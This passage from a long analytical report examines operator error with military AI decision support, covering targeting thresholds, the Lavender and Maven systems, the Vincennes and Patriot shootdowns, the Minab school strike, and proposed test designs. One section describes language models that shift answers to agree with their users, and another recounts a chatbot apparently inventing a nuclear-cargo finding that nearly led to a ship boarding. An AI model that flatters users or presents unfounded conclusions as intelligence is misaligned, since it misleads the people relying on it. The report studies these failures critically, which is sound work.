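In the second study, nearly as many people chose the model when they could adjust it by two percentiles as when they could adjust it by ten, although two percentiles can barely correct a model that is off by 17.5. A supplier could therefore make a poor system more acceptable by adding a control that does almost nothing. In the third study, people who had been able to modify the model in the first round were more likely to choose to use it unchanged in the second (30%, compared with 12% of those who hadn't). They also rated its accuracy higher relative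 to their own, although it was the same model. Part of this may have come from practice, since the other group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round. This extra confidence reduces underreliance on an accurate model, but it could increase overreliance on one that has lost accuracy after a recent move to a new theatre.

The participants changed individual forecasts without changing how the model treated the next student, so they weren't strictly steering it, and the experiments are closer to tests of partial overrides. The participants were also visitors to a university laboratory and online workers, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggested studying professional forecasters next. The experiment with US Army aviators, some of whom chose when to hand over tasks, is closer to professional use, but it didn't count mistaken decisions.

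### What a lower threshold does

Suppose a system searches a population of 100,000 for the 2,000 people who belong to an armed group. The commander can choose between two thresholds.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 1,000 (50%) | 1,600 (80%) |
| Members missed | 1,000 | 400 |
| Other people flagged | 98 (0.1%) | 980 (1%) |
| All flags | 1,098 | 2,580 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 38% |

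Even a 1% false-positive rate produces 980 false flags when applied to 98,000 people. Loosening the threshold adds 1,482 flags, of which 882, or 60%, are wrong. A commander who knew only that about nine in ten of the old flags were right could greatly overestimate how many of the new ones were right.

With the loose threshold, the system finds 600 more members but wrongly flags 882 more people. Before anyone reviews the flags, this threshold does less harm than the stricter one only if missing a member is more than 1.47 times as bad as flagging a non-member. A commander looking for people to watch might accept the loose threshold, but it is very hard to defend if a flag can lead to a strike on a family home.

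Reviewers also have less time to catch the extra mistakes. With 100 hours of analysts' time, they have about five and a half minutes per flag at the strict threshold and less than two and a half at the loose one. Even if the control works perfectly and the system flags exactly the people above the threshold, a looser setting may lead to many more operator errors.

### Acting on the wrong setting

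Suppose the day shift loosens the threshold, but an analyst on the night shift thinks it is still strict. If she accepts flags as though 9% were wrong when 38% are, she commits a mode error, which means acting on a false belief about the system's current setting. Her habits may be sensible for the strict setting.

The earlier rule for when a check is worth making shows how this leads to overreliance. Suppose she would give up 60 minutes to avoid acting on a false flag, and a check exposes 90% of false flags. At the strict setting, a check is worth about 5 minutes to her, so she skips one that takes 10. At the loose setting, a check is worth just over 20 minutes, so she would make the same 10-minute check if she knew it was worth that much.

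Every control gives operators another setting to be mistaken about. Five switches with two positions each have 32 combinations, and a new version of the model can change what each switch does. Displaying the current threshold beside the nomination helps, along with the time of the last change and the error rate that testers measured at that setting. The nomination should also show the setting under which the system produced it. Otherwise, if someone tightens the threshold after the system makes a nomination on Monday, a commander who sees it on Tuesday may think it met the stricter threshold.

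### Israel's Lavender system

The reporting on Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza, includes a dispute about thresholds. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand, found 90% accuracy, and allowed officers to act on its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man.

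The same officer described constant pressure for more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people, according to the sources. If a tenth of them were wrongly listed, that would be 3,700 people. The true number could be higher, because the error rate in a sample checked at one threshold may not apply to names added at a lower one.

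The officers also said that the definition of a Hamas operative changed, and that a broader one included police and civil defence workers. This adjustment changes what counts as an error. Flagging a police officer is no longer a mistake under the broader definition, so measured accuracy may rise while the system endangers more people who weren't fighting.

The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and says its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

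In December 2024, The Washington Post published a further investigation, Dwoskin's *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024). Its sources, many of them anonymous, also described Lavender as a program that scores people, which contradicts the military's statement. But they described more varied checks. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or its companion system, the Gospel, could take from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any corroboration, and another person said the only requirement at times was that the target was male. The military told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

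Kahn and colleagues cite that investigation for a different interpretation, arguing that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They consider the reports that operators had only seconds to decide likely incorrect. The Post's reporting supports them only in part. It shows that commanders loosened the requirements for a strike and that some reviews took hours, but it doesn't identify accepted confidence levels as the deciding factor. It also describes checks that confirmed only that a target was male, much as +972 Magazine does.

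How long a typical review took and how often anyone lowered the threshold remain disputed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

The two interpretations suggest different remedies. If analysts approved names in 20 seconds because they trusted the software, more time and better evidence on the screen could have prevented mistakes. If commanders knowingly accepted a higher rate of false identifications, a clearer explanation would have given analysts little information that could change the outcome, and a more responsive control would have helped them carry out the commanders' choice more efficiently. Both may have happened. Sources told +972 Magazine for a follow-up article that officials had greatly lowered the criteria for who could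 be killed at home and had accepted more civilian deaths in each strike.

A stricter threshold wouldn't have removed every mistake either. One officer in the first investigation described a militant who gives his phone to a son or brother. The new owner may then receive the militant's high rating, and even a strict threshold would flag him. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and changing the threshold can't correct those problems.

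### Models that agree with their users

Unlike a commander who knowingly lowers a threshold, an operator can change a language model's advice without meaning to, just by revealing what she thinks. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user "sycophancy". The hint experiments showed a related weakness, since an opinion in the prompt could change a model's answer.

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. Suppose an analyst answers about 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers about 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Now suppose the analyst states her view first, and the model adopts her answer in half the cases where they would have disagreed.

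| | Independent model | Model that often agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 76% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 11% |
| They disagree | 26% | 13% |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 85% |

The model's accuracy falls by only five points, but the analyst and the model are both wrong more than five times as often. If she investigates every disagreement, always finds the right answer, and accepts every agreement, her final error rate rises from 2% to 11%. She would also have fewer disagreements to investigate and might conclude that her judgment was improving.

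These numbers are invented, and the hint experiments measured the models' answers, not the decisions of people who read them, so neither can show how much sycophancy harms an operator's judgment. An agency can measure how much a stated opinion changes the model's answer by submitting the same case three times, once with no opinion, once with a correct one and once with a mistaken one. It can also have analysts record their first judgment where the model can't access it, which keeps the benefit of committing to an answer early without letting that answer influence the model's advice.

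It is also hard to tell whether fitting an adviser to its user's values reduces mistakes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) built three advisers from each participant's own value profile, for use in eight everyday dilemmas. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants chose which adviser they preferred and whether they would consult it, let it draft a message, or let it act for them. If advice counts as right whenever it agrees with the user's values, the study can't detect bad decisions caused by those values or by the user's beliefs about the case.

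### Triage systems that follow chosen values

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has studied the fit between algorithms and human decision-makers through its In the Moment programme, which develops algorithms for battlefield triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first. DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted people difficult scenarios, measure the attributes behind their decisions, and compare their answers with an algorithm's answers to the same scenarios.

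*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes such a test. Each triage scenario offers several choices, which represent high or low levels of an attribute such as fairness, risk aversion or moral desert (the idea that some people deserve help more than others). The tester sets a target level, and the model scores a point if it picks the matching choice. The score measures steerability, or whether the system did what the tester asked.

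A steered model can score highly and still make a troubling decision. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a model must choose whether to first treat an injured thief or an injured person who tried to stop him. Without steering, it chooses the thief because his injuries are worse. When the user asks for high moral desert, it chooses the other person and cites that person's greater "moral merit". The steering succeeded, but the system cannot determine whether moral desert was the right value to request, and a medic who ranks patients by medical need would call the new decision a mistake.

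In its research with people, DARPA's In the Moment programme mainly measures whether they are willing to delegate decisions to algorithms, rather than whether they make better decisions. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as willingness to delegate and contrasts it with technical measures such as error rate. DARPA's *In the Moment* describes the research with human participants as a test of whether people will delegate decisions to the algorithms. Kitware, a contractor on the programme, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the first phase increased trust and willingness to delegate in triage scenarios.

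The outcome measured is agreement with a trusted medic because DARPA picked scenarios in which, as *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) puts it, "there is no right answer", so nobody can count mistaken decisions in the ordinary sense. Agreement may be the best standard available when two patients have equally strong claims to treatment, but it is a poor one when the medic has misread an injury, because an algorithm that matched her would repeat the misreading.

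Greater willingness to delegate reduces errors only if the system makes better decisions than the person delegating. The second phase of In the Moment, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and aims for delegation with no human in the loop, so the person who delegates would no longer be in a position to catch mistakes.

*DoubleAgents* (2025), a smaller civilian study, measured the same thing. Its assistant coordinates people according to policies the user sets and revises. Over two sessions, ten users became more willing to let the assistant plan and act. Unlike the people who adjusted forecasts, these users could steer the system, but their greater willingness doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes.

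None of these studies directly tested whether steerability reduces operator error. A direct trial would compare the mistakes of operators who can change how the system handles later cases with those of operators who can only override single outputs. The review by Raees and Papangelis found little research on whether users can change the assistance they get, which suggests that such trials are rare, if any exist.

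*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) uses a task that would suit a test of whether adjusting the system reduces mistakes. Participants searched a simulated town for gunmen while software recommended whether to send an armoured robot into each building first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds. The system recorded its advice, the participant's choice, the time taken and whether a gunman was there, so researchers could tell whether following the advice had been a mistake. However, the experiment examined how well the software fitted a participant's values, not whether participants did better when they could adjust it themselves.

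## Operational failures and what would have prevented them

Without direct trials of steerability, field failures are the closest we have to a test under real conditions. For each failure, we can ask what was wrong, what the operator could see, whether a better explanation would have exposed the mistake, and whether any available control would have stopped it.

The evidence is stronger for the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003, which official inquiries examined with access to recorded data and witnesses, than for the failures of 2026. Most of what the public knows about those comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. In every case, we can largely only infer what would have prevented the failure. Failures are also a biased sample, because an analyst who notices an old date and drops a target doesn't trigger an inquiry. They can show how people missed a mistake, but not how often people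 in similar positions caught such mistakes.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when an Iranian Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion because, they say, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The official US investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The ship's tapes showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft climbing along a commercial air route and had received a transponder code consistent with a civilian flight. But Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner for the crew. People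 chose the label, starting with "unknown, assumed enemy", the usual one for an aircraft leaving that airfield.

The crew then became convinced that the airliner was an F-14. One sailor reported a military transponder code, though the tapes contain no such code from the airliner. The investigators thought he had probably picked up a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to the airfield while the airliner flew away from it. If so, he made a mode error, like the night-shift analyst who doesn't know that someone has loosened the threshold. Another sailor called out that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Fogarty's team attributed this to stress and an unconscious effort to make the data fit what the crew expected.

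The large screens the captain was watching showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. The altitude appeared as a number on smaller consoles, and someone had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

A better display might well have exposed the mistake. The investigation led to a recommendation to show altitude on the large screens, where the captain could have compared it with what he was hearing. The data were correct, but the crew needed them in a form they could read at a glance while under attack. That change has little to do with explaining how the software reasons.

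Aegis's tracking was already correct, so adjusting the system would not have improved it. The captain could hold his fire, which was the only control he needed. The investigators thought he might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. To that extent, Kahn and colleagues are right that the crew should have trusted the machine more. But the crew had no correct recommendation to reject, so the case is a poor example of underreliance as experiments measure it.

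### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In 2003, crews of the US Patriot air-defence system made nearly the opposite mistake. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. The software had classified the Hornet as a ballistic missile.

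A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery was working without its full communications, so its crew couldn't compare the track with the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

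A list of the features behind the classification might not have saved the Tornado. The crew would have seen a fast, descending object that sent no friendly signal, just as they would have if a missile had been coming. Knowing that the software confused some jets with missiles would have been more useful. Interpretability includes knowing when a system is likely to fail, and a crew can learn that in training, long before it has only a minute to decide.

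Patriot crews also needed to know how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot batteries had faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because many sorties never came near a battery, but it shows how habits suited to a heavy missile attack could mislead a crew when there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

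The people responsible for Patriot, unlike the captain of the Vincennes, could have removed part of the cause by adjusting the system. Narrower criteria for recognising a missile would have made the Tornado less likely to match them, but might also have caused the system to miss a real missile. A rule that made crews wait for a second source before firing would have allowed time for the reclassification the British board thought likely. The Defense Science Board recommended involving operators more in how a battery works and giving them more control over it.

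No general instruction about trust would have helped in both cases. An order to rely more on the system might have saved the airliner, but the same order contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times put the dead at 168 or more, over 100 of them under 12. The school had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a wall had separated the two by 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. The school also had its own website by the time of the strike.

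The Pentagon investigated the Iran school strike but had not published its findings by late September 2026. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a related intelligence review had been slow to start. The fullest account of the findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, as summarised by The New Indian Express.

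According to those officials, the main targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Satellite images had shown changes for almost a decade, including separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed some of them as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

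Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target and remained highly confident in its classification throughout. When reviewers rely only on the same wrong record, their reviews aren't independent, and a fifth adds almost nothing to the first. By contrast, if five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a mistake, all of them would miss it only about 3% of the time.

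The collapse of negotiations also left planners only days to assess the more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours. If they had worked around the clock for three days, checking one target at a time, they would have had a little over four minutes for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 43 minutes per target, enough to compare two satellite images but not to reopen every intelligence file. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

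#### What Maven did, and what people thought it did

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence to help planners find and rank targets. Officials cited by Bloomberg said some military personnel expected the system to detect inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in them, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

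If neither Maven nor anyone else checked whether a record was current, the software may have worked as intended while its users wrongly believed it was doing that check. They would have been wrong about when the system was likely to fail, which is a failure of interpretability even if every output accurately summarized the database. A line on the screen stating that the software had not compared the record with recent images might have corrected that belief.

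Other sources attribute the strike to human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said that analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. The compound had probably been on a target list that US officials had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes officials who spoke to The New York Times and also blamed "human error in wartime".

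That same article also describes a preliminary assessment by Central Command, which, like the other accounts, traces the mistake to intelligence maps that didn't show the school, but adds that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Some of Albergotti's sources were describing how the US normally selects such targets and didn't necessarily know how this one reached the final list. Whether software proposed the site or only passed along an existing target will remain unclear at least until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

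The old record is much less disputed, and it would have been dangerous even without AI. A commentary in Lawfare goes further, arguing that the problem was the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. This is a persuasive account of where the mistake began, but it explains less about why so many people passed it on. The pace of the work and the reported faith in Maven both matter there.

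#### What could have caught it

Most explanations of the model's output would have been useless. A confidence figure would have been high, and a faithful list of the features behind the output might have put "Revolutionary Guard facility" at the top. The date of the record might have raised doubts, but only if it showed when someone had last examined the site. Two satellite images side by side, one from before the wall and one from 2026, would have let a reviewer see that the site had changed. The analyst's note would have been better, but no display could have shown it without a connection to the system that held it.

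The military had a tool that might have found the changes. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked at Minab. The weakness of this arrangement is that the software isn't used when reviewers fail to notice an anomaly themselves.

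A rule to hold back targets with old records until analysts had checked their use might have removed the school from the list. Raising a confidence threshold wouldn't have, because everyone was confident. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets had no recent check, and comparing images and searching public sources took 30 minutes for each. Ten analysts could have finished the 100 hours of work in ten hours, but commanders would have needed to know which records were old.

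According to Bloomberg, Palantir has since developed tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for information that could disqualify it. These tools address the cause more directly than a fuller explanation would. But the press accounts don't give the tools' error rates, and the tools could have found the 2019 note only if they had access to the system where the analyst left it.

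The tool may also change how carefully people check. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of outdated records and the tool independently catches 80%. Together they would miss 14%. If the reviewers stop checking and rely on the tool, the share missed rises to 20%. That is still far better than the 70% missed without the tool, so the risk of automation bias doesn't justify leaving the tool out, though it is a reason to keep reviewers looking at the images.

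### The Chinese cargo ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes a failure in which a language model apparently introduced the mistake. An intelligence report that circulated that spring, during the war with Iran, falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

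The account rests on four anonymous sources, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the ship's manifest originated, had issued a statement. There is no published inquiry to compare the account with.

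CNN's sources said that an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship's cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that a chatbot had produced the content and misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

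The analyst made an operator error, as defined here, by sending the report. The commanders avoided one because they ultimately decided not to board the ship. An experiment that recorded only that last decision would count this as a success, even though the commanders had already acted on the report for some time.

The analyst could see the chatbot's conclusion and presumably had access to the intelligence behind it. If the chatbot had quoted the line of the manifest it relied on, checking it might have taken a minute. This kind of explanation did best in the experiments on reliance because it gives the reader something to verify. How much it would have helped depends on the mistake. Anyone could have spotted the error if the manifest listed farm machinery, but the analyst might have needed an engineer if it listed an ambiguous industrial part. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese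 ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed what the material was.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. The commanders received a document formatted like any other, and a standard format suggests that an analyst has weighed the sources. The software therefore made the finding look more plausible than the work behind it justified. The officials who stopped the operation did so by checking the evidence behind the document, which the reviewers at Minab apparently had no reason to do.

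Labelling reports that AI helped to write might have prompted an earlier check, but the label would quickly lose its value. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people in the department used its GenAI.mil service within five months. If most reports soon carry the label, commanders won't be able to use it to decide which ones to doubt. Marking each claim that no person has compared with its source would be more informative, provided that analysts don't learn to clear the marks without checking the claims.

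The chatbot could have had a standing instruction to quote the record whenever it identified cargo, but a control in the system that distributes reports would have been more dependable. That system could block any report proposing an interception unless it had the original manifest attached and a second analyst's signature. The rule would have to be set up in many places because, according to CNN's sources, different parts of the military use different tools and have no common standard for checking their output. The sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. Without a count of those errors, nobody can tell whether this one was unusual or only went further than the rest.

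### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

Single cases can't show whether AI made targeting more or less accurate overall. In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars, which records reported civilian casualties, tried to address this by comparing US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's first computer vision tools reached the country in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes that date from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

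| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The effect of the higher toll is uncertain because, with so few strikes, chance could easily produce the gap between one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31).

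Much besides Maven also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which, according to The Intercept (2020), removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that the designation let the military target anyone it judged to be a member of the armed group Al Shabab, after less coordination between agencies. Looser rules could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without software.

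The timing points towards the looser rules rather than Maven. Amnesty International's figures, reported by SpaceWar in 2019, show 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation and 47 in 2018. That is about 3.8 a month over the last nine months of 2017 and 3.9 a month in 2018, so the pace barely changed when Maven arrived. Strikes jumped to 24 in the first two months of 2019, but Maven had been there for a year by then. Amnesty and Airwars may not count strikes in the same way. Even so, the "before" period is a poor baseline because it combines more than a year under the strict rules with several months under the loose ones.

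None of this shows that Maven did no harm. Its aims included more targets and faster strikes, and a tool can increase total harm even while it makes each decision more accurate. If it cut civilian deaths per strike by a quarter but doubled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Manson's book also describes early Maven models that detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had collected much of their first training footage there.

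*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) claims there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that claim, which is narrower than the headline. They can't show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi concedes that other factors contributed. A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules.

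It would also need to separate what the software detected from how people interpreted it. Shabibi describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the fatal mistake was treating it as a threat, so better vehicle detection would not have prevented the strike.

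Researchers would need to know which strikes used AI and what the operators saw. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI and may not always have a record. When reporters working on Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) asked about particular airstrikes, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether they involved AI.

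## What the rules require, and how to test operator and system together

If a military can't tell which of its strikes involved AI, it can't tell whether AI made its analysts more accurate, and few current rules would require it to find out. The rules call for understandable systems, trained operators and some form of human control, but none of the main texts limits how often operators may follow wrong advice or reject correct advice.

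### Which rules cover decision support

The main US policy on lethal autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. They reject the assumption that such software leaves human judgment intact, because the software narrows the choices before anyone sees them. For example, an analyst might carefully review the 20 targets the software ranks highest and never look at those ranked lower.

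Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he cited new threats and lessons from Iran, and gave mine-hunting machines and missile interceptors as examples. An update focused on such systems could still leave out decision support.

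International commitments cover more systems but are harder to enforce. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly covers decision support. Under the declaration, states should test systems rigorously and train personnel to guard against automation bias, but it isn't legally binding. Under NATO's 2021 principles, people should be able to understand, trace and switch off AI. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence and requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of systems and their outputs.

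The EU's AI Act is binding and more specific, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For high-risk civilian uses, such as deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits, Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that state their accuracy. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

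In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules for "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. The rules don't cover national security systems. Agencies must test a high-impact system before they use it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal.

A welfare office could meet many of these demands with a course on automation bias, an on-screen explanation and an override button, and its caseworkers might still suspend as many honest claimants' payments as before. Stating the system's accuracy doesn't show how many errors caseworkers will make, because that also depends on how often they follow wrong advice (*f*) and reject right advice (*u*).

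The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets a 30-day target for putting new models into use. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the president told the armed forces and security agencies in June to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Stanley (2026), told Congress that the strategy was working in the Iran war, citing four times as many users, eight times as much daily AI data consumption and less time to coordinate targeting. None of these figures measures whether analysts chose better targets.

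### What Congress has proposed

The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would close the gap in Directive 3000.09. It would require the Pentagon to have guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The bill would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports, and a framework for deploying new models faster.

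The Senate committee's version would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository for failures and near misses. It also comes closer to requiring results, because the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". But the office could meet that standard by testing the software without its operators. The Arms Control Association also notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

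One proposal does include a numerical comparison. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. The defence secretary could waive the ban. A waiver would require certification that the system errs no more often than human operators doing comparable work, according to *New Bill Opens Door for Killer AI Weapons* (Fleetwood, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the bill. Such a comparison could justify replacing an operator, but it wouldn't show how well the operator performs with the system's advice.

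None of this was law by mid-November 2026, but an agency doesn't need a new law to run a test. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the defence bill's future uncertain, with Congress still to negotiate a final version before control of both chambers changes.

### Designing a joint test

Suppose a defence ministry wants to know whether analysts make better decisions with a new display that shows each source's date and original beside a nomination. Before the test, it should define the task, decide how much worse it is to approve a wrong nomination than to reject a right one, and set a pass mark. If it decides how to weigh the two errors after seeing the results, it can make almost any display look better.

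The definition has to be narrow. Probasco and colleagues warn that suppliers have advertised language models as something like an all-purpose "battle buddy", which encourages operators to use them for tasks nobody has tested them on. A good result on nominating buildings is weak evidence that the same software plans routes well.

The ministry then needs cases in which it knows the truth. Past targets that investigators later verified are the most realistic, but there may be few of them, and they may not be typical. The testers can add constructed cases and seed errors of several kinds:

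- an accurate photograph with an outdated record of who uses the building
- three reports that all repeat one informant
- a document that the enemy planted
- a truck that the model has misidentified as a rocket launcher
- written reasoning that cites a report which doesn't support it

A few real targets that the system fails to flag would test for errors of omission. Most seeded errors should be ones an analyst could catch from the material available. The rest should require another drone pass or a phone call to catch, which would test whether she seeks more information.

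The participants should come from the units that will use the system, including the night shift. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people instead. Testers should use time limits from real operations and include both a busy day and a quiet one. If a commander normally approves what the analyst submits, the commander should take part too, because each may rely on the other to check.

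Testers should assign the displays to analysts at random. Otherwise the keenest analysts may volunteer for the new one and make it look better than it is. If analysts in one room share tips, the testers should assign whole rooms instead of individuals. They also need a group that judges the same cases without any advice. They can measure the system alone by scoring its recommendations, which requires no extra participants.

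#### Testing a control

Tests of the controls should use a recurring fault, such as a village where families share phones, rather than a false nomination written on the screen, which no adjustment could have prevented. Some analysts could then tell the system to give phone locations less weight in that village, while others could only override each nomination. Testers would also check villages with good phone data for unwanted side effects, as in the earlier tests of steerability.

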